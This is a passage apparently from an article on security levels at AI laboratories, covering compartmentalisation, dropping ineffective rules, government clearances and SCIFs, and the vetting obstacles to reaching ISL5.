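Compartments come later because badly drawn ones can do real damage. OpenAI's "tents", which gave people access to everything in a project or nothing, are a warning. By the end of the quarter, managers will know which people regularly need each other's results and can avoid separating them. The laboratory should also be willing to drop measures at the end of the year. If a rule took each researcher ten minutes a day and no test showed any benefit, keeping it would make the other rules harder to defend.

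If the laboratory decides it needs ISL4, it should start the slow work on buildings and vetting before the year ends. It can pay for much of this itself, but it needs the government for clearances and accredited SCIFs. Officials may also know of threats that the laboratory doesn't. The laboratory should find out whom to contact in government before an emergency.

An AI company would find it hard to use government help at the highest level. ISL5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by one country. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people working on the equivalent level for model weights. She argued that AI companies can't work with only US citizens and that American clearances take too long for the industry. She wants government and industry to develop new kinds of vetting together. Until they do, a 300-person laboratory can't reach ISL5 just by spending more.
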